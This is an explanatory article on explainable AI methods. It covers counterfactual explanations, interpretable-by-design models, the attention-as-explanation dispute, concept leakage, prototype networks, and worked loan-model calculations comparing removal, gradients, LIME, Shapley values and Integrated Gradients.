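# Whether explanation methods reveal how AI models reach their outputs

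## What an explanation of a model's output claims

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a model produced a given output. Its methods range from heat maps over the pixels of a photograph to a chatbot's written reasons for its answer. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, and lenders use them to tell applicants why an application failed. Many of these methods produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the model has been trained. Such a procedure will return a result for nearly any model, but the result may not be true of the model. Checking whether it is true requires first deciding what the explanation claims.

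### What there is to explain

A trained model is a mathematical function. It takes a list of features, which are the separate parts of its input (such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word), and returns a number called the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the score as f(x), where x is a list of d numbers, one for each feature. A model that chooses among several answers has a score for each, and an explanation concerns one of those scores. Turning the score into a decision is a separate step. For example, a bank might set a pass mark.

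If f is a short formula, a person can read it. If f is a neural network, they cannot, because nobody writes down its rules. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the training procedure for current systems, and this procedure improves the network at its task by adjusting billions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections.

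In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a mortgage applicant, Lucie, whose bank turns her down because a network called SmartCredit has scored her at 550 out of 1,000. The bank shows her the network's design, which has ten layers of 128 neurons, small units that each combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result, with about 150,000 weighted connections between them. It explains that the network was trained on millions of old credit files, with its weights changed repeatedly until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. It also lets her watch the roughly 100,000 numbers in her file pass through the layers to produce the 550. When she asks what 13,483, the first output of a neuron in the middle, has to do with her creditworthiness, the bank answers that the number means nothing by itself.

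SmartCredit is tiny by present standards, and none of the calculation behind Lucie's score is hidden from her. She still cannot tell whether what counted against her was her income, some late card payments in her twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The weights determine the arithmetic, but nothing in them labels what each part of it deals with. Adding labels afterwards is hard, partly because a single neuron can respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this difficulty at length.

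Lucie wants a local explanation, an account of why the model gave one output for one input. Much of what the bank offers her is part of a global explanation, an account of how the model treats inputs in general. A good explanation of one kind can be a poor substitute for the other. Income may matter most across a million applicants but hardly at all for one with a bankruptcy on file, and an accurate explanation of that applicant's result may be wrong for the next applicant.

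### One refusal, three claims

Even a local explanation can be any of three kinds of claim. It may be a claim about behaviour, that the output would have changed in a particular way if a certain feature had been different. It may be a claim about computation, that certain internal steps produced the output. Or it may be a claim about reasons, that the output was based on a consideration a person would recognise as relevant, such as whether the applicant can afford the repayments. Much of the confusion arises because people use the word "because" for all three.

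A model small enough to work by hand shows how they come apart. Suppose a bank scores applicants like this, with a pass mark of 60:

score = 60 + (income − typical income in the postcode) ÷ £1,000 − 5 × missed payments

An applicant earns £30,000, lives where the typical income is £40,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 60 − 10 − 5 = 45, and the bank refuses the loan. It then writes to tell her that it refused because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) recommends this form of explanation.

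The letter is true as a claim about the model's behaviour. With an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged, the score is 60 + 5 − 5 = 60. Anyone who can run the model can confirm this by feeding in the altered file, without seeing how the model works inside. This is why the approach appeals to Wachter and colleagues, who distinguish how a decision depends on outside facts from the algorithm's internal logic. They argue that people can understand, contest and act on a decision by knowing how it depends on those facts.

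A counterfactual explanation describes only how the model's output would change if one feature changed and the others stayed fixed, and in practice the others seldom stay fixed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers length of employment as well as income. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to reach the income target resets their length of employment to zero. The lender may then refuse them again, so the explanation was bad advice even though it was correct about the model.

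The applicant with richer neighbours will probably also infer from her letter that the bank doubts whether a person on £30,000 can keep up the repayments. That is false as a claim about the bank's reasons. Somebody with the same income and the same missed payment, in a postcode where the typical income is £25,000, scores 60 and gets the loan, and the formula does not include the size of the loan. The letter never mentioned affordability. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that such inferences are to be expected, since people make sense of an AI system with the everyday concepts they use for behaviour in general. They hold that an explanation's success depends on what the person takes from it as well as on what it contains.

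A claim about a model's computation can be true when a related claim about its behaviour is false, and the reverse can also happen. The missed payment did take five points off the applicant's score, but she would not have got the loan without it, because her score would have been 50, still below the pass mark. A similar difference can arise with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give. Official guidance allows a lender to find them by checking where the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that this comparison ignores how close anyone came to passing. A statement of principal reasons and a counterfactual can therefore name different features for the same refusal, and both can be correct.

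Conversely, imagine a second bank whose network has memorised a starting figure for each postcode, which is 20 for hers. It adds a point for every £1,000 of income and takes off five for each missed payment, so her score is 20 + 30 − 5 = 45. This network gives every applicant the same score as the first bank's formula, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart, and the same counterfactuals are true of both. Yet the explanation "the model worked out how far her income fell short of her neighbours'" is true of the first bank's model but false of the second's, which never computes a shortfall.

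Barez and colleagues treat this as a general limit on behavioural testing, because models with the same input–output behaviour may compute their outputs very differently, one soundly and another through a brittle shortcut. But two models that agree on every possible input will also fail on the same inputs, so the brittleness can only show where their outputs differ. In practice, models that match on the tested inputs do differ on others, or after people change them. If local incomes rise and the first bank updates its table of typical incomes, its scores will change, but the second bank has only memorised figures and no table to update.

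An explanation can draw on information from inside a network and still be wrong about how the network computed its output. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) finds no guarantee that such explanations come from the same operation that generated the decision.

A full and correct account of the computation also does not settle the question of reasons. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules are too complex to grasp, from nonintuitive models, whose rules a person can follow but not make sense of. The first bank's formula is easy to follow, but it does not show why other people's incomes should bear on whether this applicant repays. The pattern may have held in the bank's old records, or somebody may have chosen the feature for want of a better one. Selbst and Barocas conclude that the answer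 has to come from how people built the model. If they are right, a method that examines only the finished model cannot supply that answer, however accurate the method is.

### The main families of method

Feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to one output. A counterfactual example is an altered input, usually as close as possible to the original, that changes the model's output. Analysis of internal activations studies the numbers that pass between a network's neurons as it processes an input, and looks for the parts that carry particular information or produce a particular behaviour. Language models can also write their own explanations, either on request or as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before an answer.

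Some of these methods match one kind of claim fairly well. A counterfactual example makes a claim about behaviour, and analysis of activations aims to describe computation. An explanation in the model's own words usually reads as a statement of reasons, but good wording is not evidence about the computation. Feature attribution is harder to classify, because a reader could take "income: −10" as a forecast of what a pay rise would do, a record of the model's arithmetic, or the bank's grounds for refusing. Sarpong and Commey warn particularly against the first, causal reading, because most attribution methods compute quantities relative to a chosen reference, and these show what would happen if the feature really changed only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

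### How people use them

Most people nonetheless seem to use attribution. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Respondents could give several answers, and 70.6% had used feature attribution, compared with 26.5% for counterfactual explanations and 11.8% for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computation. The 24 who used attribution named 16 different techniques between them.

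Respondents' reasons for picking their method included ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), its popularity (47.1%), and the rigorous research behind it (29.4%). Some 14.7% assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and another 8.8% had not checked and were not sure. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat these two groups, 23.5% in total, as having failed to evaluate faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents what the model does.

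The most common check, which 44.1% reported, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. An explanation can pass this check and still be wrong about how the model reached its output. For example, a loan officer would find "income too low to afford the loan" sensible, even though it would be wrong about the bank's formula.

The sample is small, so each respondent accounts for about three percentage points, and 70.6% worked in academia. According to the paper, people who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to respond, which could partly explain why 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly. The survey is decent evidence that unchecked use is common among people who know the field, but it doesn't show how common it is in banks or hospitals.

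Moshkovitz and colleagues trace the problem to researchers developing methods before defining what those methods should achieve, if they define it at all. They took 617 papers on explainability from recent editions of three leading conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By this count, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. They argue that deep learning could succeed ahead of its theory because rising accuracy was a clear signal of progress, and that research on explanations has no comparable signal. They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, because the goal of finding the smallest change that alters the output is precise enough to test.

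The count is rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That error rate is about as large as the 11% in question, so it is safer to say that few papers define their goal than to give an exact figure. The count also covers a mix of papers. By their own description, about a quarter are mainly about post-hoc explanation of black-box models, whose workings a person cannot read, and half are mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

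## Models that permit explanation techniques and models built for them

Most explanation techniques require little of a model. A model permits a technique if somebody with the right access can run it on the model and get a result. Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes, so they need only query access, the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly, which usually requires access to the weights. Other techniques need a record of the network's activations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) lists similarly modest requirements, such as knowing the training data.

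These requirements concern access, so even an untrained network can meet them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods found linguistic properties as strongly in untrained networks as in trained ones, so these findings cannot show that training taught the network grammar.

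Perturbation can go wrong in a different way. Suppose the bank whose network has memorised a starting figure for each postcode wants to know how much the postcode counted towards the applicant's score of 45. An analyst blanks out the postcode and runs the file again. The network was never trained on a file without a postcode, so it might return 20 or 80. The technique subtracts that number from 45 and reports the difference as the postcode's contribution. But the blanked file is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the network was trained on, so the network's response to it may mean little.

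*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) demonstrated the problem in RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. RoBERTa has a symbol for a missing word, but models of this kind usually train with only about 15% of words masked, and the later training for a particular task (fine-tuning) normally uses complete texts. When the researchers masked every word, leaving only the length of the text to go on, the ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Masking ran without trouble, but its results partly reflected how unusual the input was.

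### Two ways of building for explanation

An interpretable model is one whose computation is simple enough for a person to read as the explanation. A scoring system gives points for each feature, or each range of a feature, and adds them up. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) classes it as a kind of linear model, a weighted sum of features. A rule list is a chain of conditions, such as "if the applicant has missed more than two payments, refuse; otherwise, if income is under £20,000, refuse; otherwise approve". A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights, so income might matter a great deal up to £40,000 and hardly at all above that. In all these models, the explanation consists of the steps the model took, so no separate method has to reconstruct them.

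The alternative is to train a network so that an explanation technique gives valid results on it, even though the network itself remains unreadable. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this for masking. They left half the texts in each training batch whole and masked a random share of the words, between 0 and 100%, in each of the others, so that the models became used to missing words. Across 16 datasets, the models lost no accuracy on complete texts, though they needed up to about twice as much training. After this training, they did about as well with every word masked as they would have by always giving the most common answer.

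The researchers also used a statistical test for unusual inputs to compare the activations on masked texts with those on familiar ones. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. The researchers note that such a test can detect an unfamiliar input but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

Nobody can understand the resulting network just by reading it, and its training prepares it only for questions about missing words. The training also doesn't make every technique that ranks words reliable. On sentences from film reviews, one gradient-based method was worse than random choice at identifying important words. Even a valid answer about one missing word doesn't show what would happen if two were missing. If a review calls a film "dull" and "tedious", removing either word may not change the output because the other remains.

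Training a model to explain its outputs can also produce misleading explanations. In some systems, one network selects a rationale, a set of words offered as the reason for the output, and another predicts the output from those words alone. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues report that the selecting network often learns to encode the answer in its selection. For instance, it could pass on the first word of every favourable review and the last word of every hostile one, and the predicting network would only have to learn that code.

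### Five conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), gives five conditions a model must meet to count as built for explanation. The researchers used these conditions in designing their own language model, Steerling-8B.

A third bank can illustrate all five. Its network reads an applicant's account statements and computes two numbers from 0 to 10, labelled "affordability" and "reliability", and a leftover number for anything else it has picked up:

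score = 5 × affordability + 3 × reliability + leftover

An applicant with 4 for affordability, 5 for reliability and a leftover of 10 scores 20 + 15 + 10 = 45. The labelled layer is a concept bottleneck, which forces a prediction to pass through variables with human labels. (Strict versions have no leftover.)

- **Nativeness** requires the variables in the explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. The bank's affordability number qualifies, because the score is partly made from it. If the analyst had instead trained a probe to estimate affordability from the network's activations, the estimate might be accurate even though the network made no use of affordability.

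- **Agreement** requires the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody intervenes. Here the explanation predicts that raising affordability from 4 to 6 will add ten points, and running the altered model gives exactly 55. A gradient can fail this test. If a model's score were flat in income up to £35,000 and then rose, the slope at £30,000 would wrongly predict that a £10,000 pay rise would make no difference.

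- **Validity** requires training to have prepared the model for the intervention. Setting affordability to 6 is valid if the network produced such values in training, but setting it to 500 is not. For questions about missing words, masked training is what meets this condition.

- **Interpretation** requires the human description of a variable to be accurate. If the affordability number also carried information about the applicant's postcode, the arithmetic would still be right but the label would be incomplete. The paper's own example is a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

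- **Coverage** requires the labelled variables to account for at least a stated share of the output, with the remainder reported openly. On a simple count, 35 of this applicant's 45 points come from labelled variables, or 78%. Another applicant might get 5 points from them and 40 from the leftover, and an explanation in terms of affordability and reliability would then leave out nearly everything.

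Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs claim inherent interpretability only for specified questions, and explicitly not for every neuron. The bank can say how an affordability of 4 affected the score, but it may not know how the network got 4 from the statements. The claim also depends on the chosen tolerance and share. A bank that required only 5% coverage could call a model inherently interpretable when nearly all of its score was leftover, so the term means little without those figures.

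### Simple forms that are hard to read

A linear model with thousands of coefficients easily meets the condition of agreement, since each coefficient gives the exact effect on the score of changing its feature. Whether the model is readable depends on the definition of readability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes simulatability, where a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, from decomposability, where each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A very large linear model can be decomposable without being simulatable. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

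Model size is less of a problem for local explanations. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that the complexity of a single prediction from a rule-based model depends on the conditions in the rule that applied, while the complexity of the whole model grows with the number and length of its rules. An applicant might therefore get a clear reason from a list of 5,000 rules, even though no regulator could understand the whole list.

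Even a single coefficient is easy to misread. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In both cases the coefficient accurately describes the model's arithmetic, but a reader who takes it as a fact about vaccines will be wrong in at least one of them.

A short decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions, can still be unreadable if its inputs have no clear meaning. For example, its only question might be whether "component 17", a blend of 200 columns of account data, exceeds 0.3. A reader could follow that step without being able to say what it means. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) conclude from their experience of real applications that models are only as interpretable as their features.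 Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs like this to match neural networks, which can work from raw data that people recognise. A simpler model may therefore be no easier to understand, because its inputs are harder to interpret.

Plain features do not guarantee a good explanation either. A decision tree might first test whether income is above £30,000 and then, on both branches, refuse anyone with more than two missed payments. For an applicant on £50,000 with three missed payments, the path reads "income above £30,000, more than two missed payments: refuse". This path accurately records the computation, but it includes income, which made no difference because both branches refuse anyone with three missed payments. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that paths through decision trees can contain arbitrarily many redundant conditions of this kind.

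### The dispute over attention

Many language models contain an attention step, which gives each word a weight and uses these weights to average the network's internal representations of the words. The weights add up to one and look like a ready-made feature attribution, so researchers often presented them as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward.

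"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with gradients, on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. The average for film reviews was 0.37. The paper then searched for different attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model gave heavy attention to the word "waste", but alternative weights that stressed "was" produced the same output of 0.01. The paper argues that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

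With a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement between attention weights and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that agreement is lower in recurrent networks because they combine information across words before applying attention. A recurrent network's representation at the position of "waste" may contain information from the whole review, and the attention weight applies to all of it.

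Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. The component that computes attention learns together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had separated the two and made up new weights for each text individually, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. In Guide Labs' terms, this is largely an objection about validity. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation is not false just because another exists.

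Their own tests partly supported each side. When they forced all the attention weights to be equal, performance on two news-sorting tasks barely fell, in one case from 0.964 to 0.960 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Attention contributed almost nothing to performance on those tasks, so they could not settle the question. On four other tasks, they trained complete models to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words. The models managed this, though their attention weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had.

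Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, although on one medical task the two sets did equally well. The original weights seem to carry information about which words are useful. But the original network could have reached the same outputs with different weights, which is a serious problem for anyone who presents the original ones as the one true account of its decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether such weights explain a decision depends on whether one wants faithfulness or plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person.

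Attention weights are clearly native to the model, since the network uses them in its calculation. They are harder to interpret, because a weight on a mixture of words can't be read as the importance of a single word. Later research has found readable patterns in attention, and *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes parts of a model that consistently attend to a fixed position or a grammatical relation. But *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that establishing a causal role requires intervening on the weights, not just looking at them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and notes that most of the earlier evidence came from classifiers rather than models that generate text.

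### Concept leakage

A concept bottleneck can still have the labelling problem, even though its designers choose the labels in advance and train the variables to match them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the variables can carry much more information than their labels describe, a fault known as concept leakage.

In their clearest experiment, a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its bottleneck had only two variables, "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both was "no" for every image. A model relying only on these variables should have been right 50% of the time, but this one was right 69% of the time.

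Information leaked because the variables held probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. The probability of "four" depends on an image's shape, so even when the image shows another digit, small differences in that probability reveal something about which digit it is. The network that judged odd or even learned to use those differences. The researchers had not encouraged the leak, since they finished training the concept variables before introducing the odd-or-even task.

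This undermines the main use of such a model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a system that diagnoses Parkinson's disease through a variable labelled "increased tremors". If that variable predicts the disease well, a doctor would naturally infer that tremors and Parkinson's are associated in the data. But the variable might predict well because of other information it carries.

The obvious remedies helped only partly. In an artificial task that depended on three independent concepts, a model with variables for only two of them performed almost perfectly, because those variables also encoded information about the third. Adding an unlabelled variable did not fix this, since it did not consistently encode the missing concept and sometimes encoded information about the labelled ones. Even after correlations between variables were removed, they remained dependent enough for one to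 reveal another. Converting the probabilities to yes-or-no answers stops a model from passing extra information through them, as the digit model did, but even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than expected.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts. One response it describes is to add a side channel from the image directly to the prediction, so that other information no longer has to pass through the concepts. The leftover in the third bank's score has a similar role. It can make the labels more accurate, but the labels then cover less of the score, and the experiment with the spare variable suggests that the labelled numbers may still carry other information.

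### Prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a classification by showing similar training images. ProtoPNet, a well-known example, classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing patches of it with prototypes, which are patches from its training photographs, and adding up the similarities. It can then show the user which patches it matched. The similarity scores feed into the decision, but they are based on the network's internal representations of the patches and may differ from the similarity a user sees.

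Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) show in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a prototype network can treat parts of images as similar when they look different to a person. They took correctly classified photographs in which the network had matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head, and added noise too faint for a person to see. The network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, in one case with a higher similarity than before. One could object that such carefully designed noise doesn't occur by accident.

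Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. Similar differences might arise in practice if pictures came from different sources. When they later showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had learned to rely partly on the compression marks, which were a spurious cue: a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. Its explanations had shown matching patches of bird and given the user no sign that compression mattered.

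People can usually tell when a network has wrongly matched a head to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where users may rely on the network to point out patterns that people do not already know. They found that training on altered images made the explanations more robust but somewhat reduced the network's accuracy. *Birds look like cars* (2025), which also attacks prototype networks, argues that it is hard to call any deep architecture interpretable by design, and that one can only say whether a particular trained network looks interpretable.

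## What feature attribution measures

There are many ways to calculate how much a feature contributed to an output, and two correct calculations on the same model can disagree because they measure different things. In their 2026 survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that nobody can interpret the scores without knowing those assumptions.

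Two loan models, small enough to check by hand, show what the main methods compute. Each takes two features, good income (a) and low debt (b), coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and outputs 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. The AND model approves only applicants with both features, while the OR model approves anyone with at least one.

| Applicant | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
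| Good income only | 0 | 1 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |

The applicant in this example has both features, so both models approve her. Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of a feature. Here the baseline is an applicant with neither feature, whom both models reject.

### Removing one feature

The simplest method sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how far the output falls:

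removal score = f(applicant) − f(applicant with that feature at its baseline value)

In the AND model, income scores f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 0 = 1, and debt scores f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 − 0 = 1. In the OR model, both score 1 − 1 = 0.

These numbers describe the model's counterfactual behaviour, meaning whether its output would have changed if the applicant had lacked only the feature being scored.

The OR model uses income and debt even though both score zero, since it would refuse her if both were removed. Removing only one changes nothing because the other is enough for approval, as with "dull" and "tedious" in the film review. In the AND model, each feature scores 1, but these scores are not shares of the approval, because they add up to 2 and the output rose by only 1. Removing whole groups of features avoids some of these problems, and the faithfulness tests called comprehensiveness and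 sufficiency work this way.

The method is called occlusion when it is applied to photographs. It covers one patch at a time and records the change in the score. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the score for "dog" almost unchanged.

### Gradients

A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output would change if that feature changed very slightly. A yes/no feature can't change slightly, so computing gradients for the loan models requires formulas that also work between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, and OR becomes a + b − ab. Both formulas give the right output for all four kinds of applicant.

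The slope of ab with respect to a is b, which is 1 for this applicant. The slope of a + b − ab with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0. The slopes for debt are the same, so gradients match the removal scores in both models. They match because each formula is linear in each feature, which is rarely true of a neural network.

Sarpong and Commey give an example in which a feature's gradient differs greatly from the effect of removing the feature. Their model has one feature and the formula f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but most of the rise happens early, and at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034. Removing the feature would eliminate almost the whole output, yet the gradient makes it look irrelevant. This problem is called saturation. The gradient is still correct, but it describes only the effect of very small changes.

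### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on all of them, and fits a weighted sum of features to the outputs. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. With two features, LIME looks for the numbers c, w₁ and w₂ that make this total as small as possible:

total = sum over copies of: similarity × [f(copy) − (c + w₁a + w₂b)]²

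The attributions are w₁ and w₂. (The full method also has a penalty that keeps the weighted sum short when there are many features.)

There are only four possible copies of the loan applicant. Suppose the unaltered copy has a similarity of 1, and each removed feature halves it. The best fits are then:

- AND: −4/9 + (2/3)a + (2/3)b
- OR: 4/9 + (1/3)a + (1/3)b

LIME gives each feature a score of 2/3 in the AND model and 1/3 in the OR model. These scores depend on halving the similarity with each removal. If each removal instead multiplies the similarity by p, the scores are 1/(1 + p) for AND and p/(1 + p) for OR. When p is close to 0, only the nearest copies matter and the scores approach the removal scores of 1 and 0. When p is 1, every copy counts equally and both models get 1/2. Whether LIME's scores differ between the two models therefore depends on p, a setting unrelated to either model.

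LIME finds the weighted sum that best approximates the model on altered copies of an input. The approximation may be poor. For the baseline applicant, for example, the AND fit gives −4/9, while the model gives 0.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. In feature attribution, the features are the players. They start at the baseline and switch to the applicant's values one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it switches. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

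| Order of joining | AND: income | AND: debt | OR: income | OR: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Debt, then income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the AND model, the second feature to join gets all the credit, and in the OR model, the first one does. Averaging over both orders removes this difference, so each feature gets 1/2 in both models.

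A feature's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the output on average, over every order in which the features could be added. The 1/2 is an average of 0 and 1, and adding or removing a good income never changes the output of either model by a half. The score also doesn't show what would happen if the applicant lost her good income, since it is 1/2 in both models, but she would lose the loan under AND and keep it under OR.

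For a model with any number of features, the formula is:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

The value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in the set S are present. In the loan example, the absent features take their baseline values.

An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of features. Twenty features make more than a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible with more than twenty features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. KernelSHAP works like LIME but uses a particular measure of similarity and requires the weighted sum to match the model's output exactly for both the original input and the baseline. TreeSHAP uses the structure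 of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients was designed for neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope of f with respect to feature i, at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

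In the loan example, a and b both equal α at every point on the line. The slope of AND with respect to income is b = α, which averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope of OR is 1 − b = 1 − α, which also averages 1/2. Income therefore gets 1/2 in both models, even though its effect grows along the line in AND and shrinks in OR. Debt gets 1/2 in both models by the same calculation.

This method measures how much of the change in output comes through each feature as all the features move steadily from the baseline to the input. Because it uses the whole path, it handles saturation. In Sarpong and Commey's one-feature example, it gives the feature the full 0.993. Software usually estimates the integral using 20 to 300 points along the path.

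Integrated Gradients agrees with Shapley values here partly because of the values the formula gives between 0 (no) and 1 (yes). The formula a²b also gives the right AND output for all four kinds of applicant, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Along the line a = b = α, its slope with respect to income is 2ab = 2α², which averages 2/3, and its slope with respect to debt is a² = α², which averages 1/3. Integrated Gradients therefore credits income twice as much as debt, while the Shapley values stay at 1/2 each because they use only the four real kinds of applicant. A neural network trained on yes/no applications could match either formula between 0 and 1, and testing it on such applications would not distinguish the two.

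"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" states that it does not address interactions between features or the logic the network employs. This leaves out the difference between a network that computes the AND of two features and one that computes the OR.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses gradients inside an image network. A late layer of the network produces a stack of grids, each recording how strongly a visual pattern appears at each place in the image. For a chosen answer, such as "dog", Grad-CAM calculates how fast the answer's score would rise with each value in the grids, then averages these rates over each grid. It multiplies each grid by its average, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image as a heat map.

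The heat map shows where the picture contains patterns that, on average, raise this score. It is coarse, and it does not divide the score among the pixels. Sarpong and Commey report that the averaging step can also produce maps that misrepresent the prediction. The loan models have no grids, so Grad-CAM cannot be run on them.

### Completeness and linearity

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline. For the loan applicant, that difference is 1 − 0 = 1 in both models.

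| Method | AND: each feature | AND: total | OR: each feature | OR: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME (similarity halves) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients (ab and a + b − ab) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are the only complete methods here, and they fail to distinguish the models, while the methods that lack completeness succeed. This is despite completeness making a set of scores look like a full account of the output. Income and debt play interchangeable roles in each model, so a symmetrical method, which treats them alike, must give them equal scores. If the method is also complete, the scores must add up to 1, so any method with both properties would give income and debt 1/2 each in every one of these models.

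Linearity has a weaker and a stronger definition. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses the weaker one, under which, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature must get the score it would have if its function were the whole model. The paper proves that methods which are both complete and linear in this sense can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey use the stronger definition, under which combining two models must combine their attributions in the same way. The loan models add up to ab + (a + b − ab) = a + b, where each feature should score 1. Both methods give that score, Shapley values as 1/2 + 1/2 and removal as 1 + 0. Removal is therefore linear, even though it is not complete.

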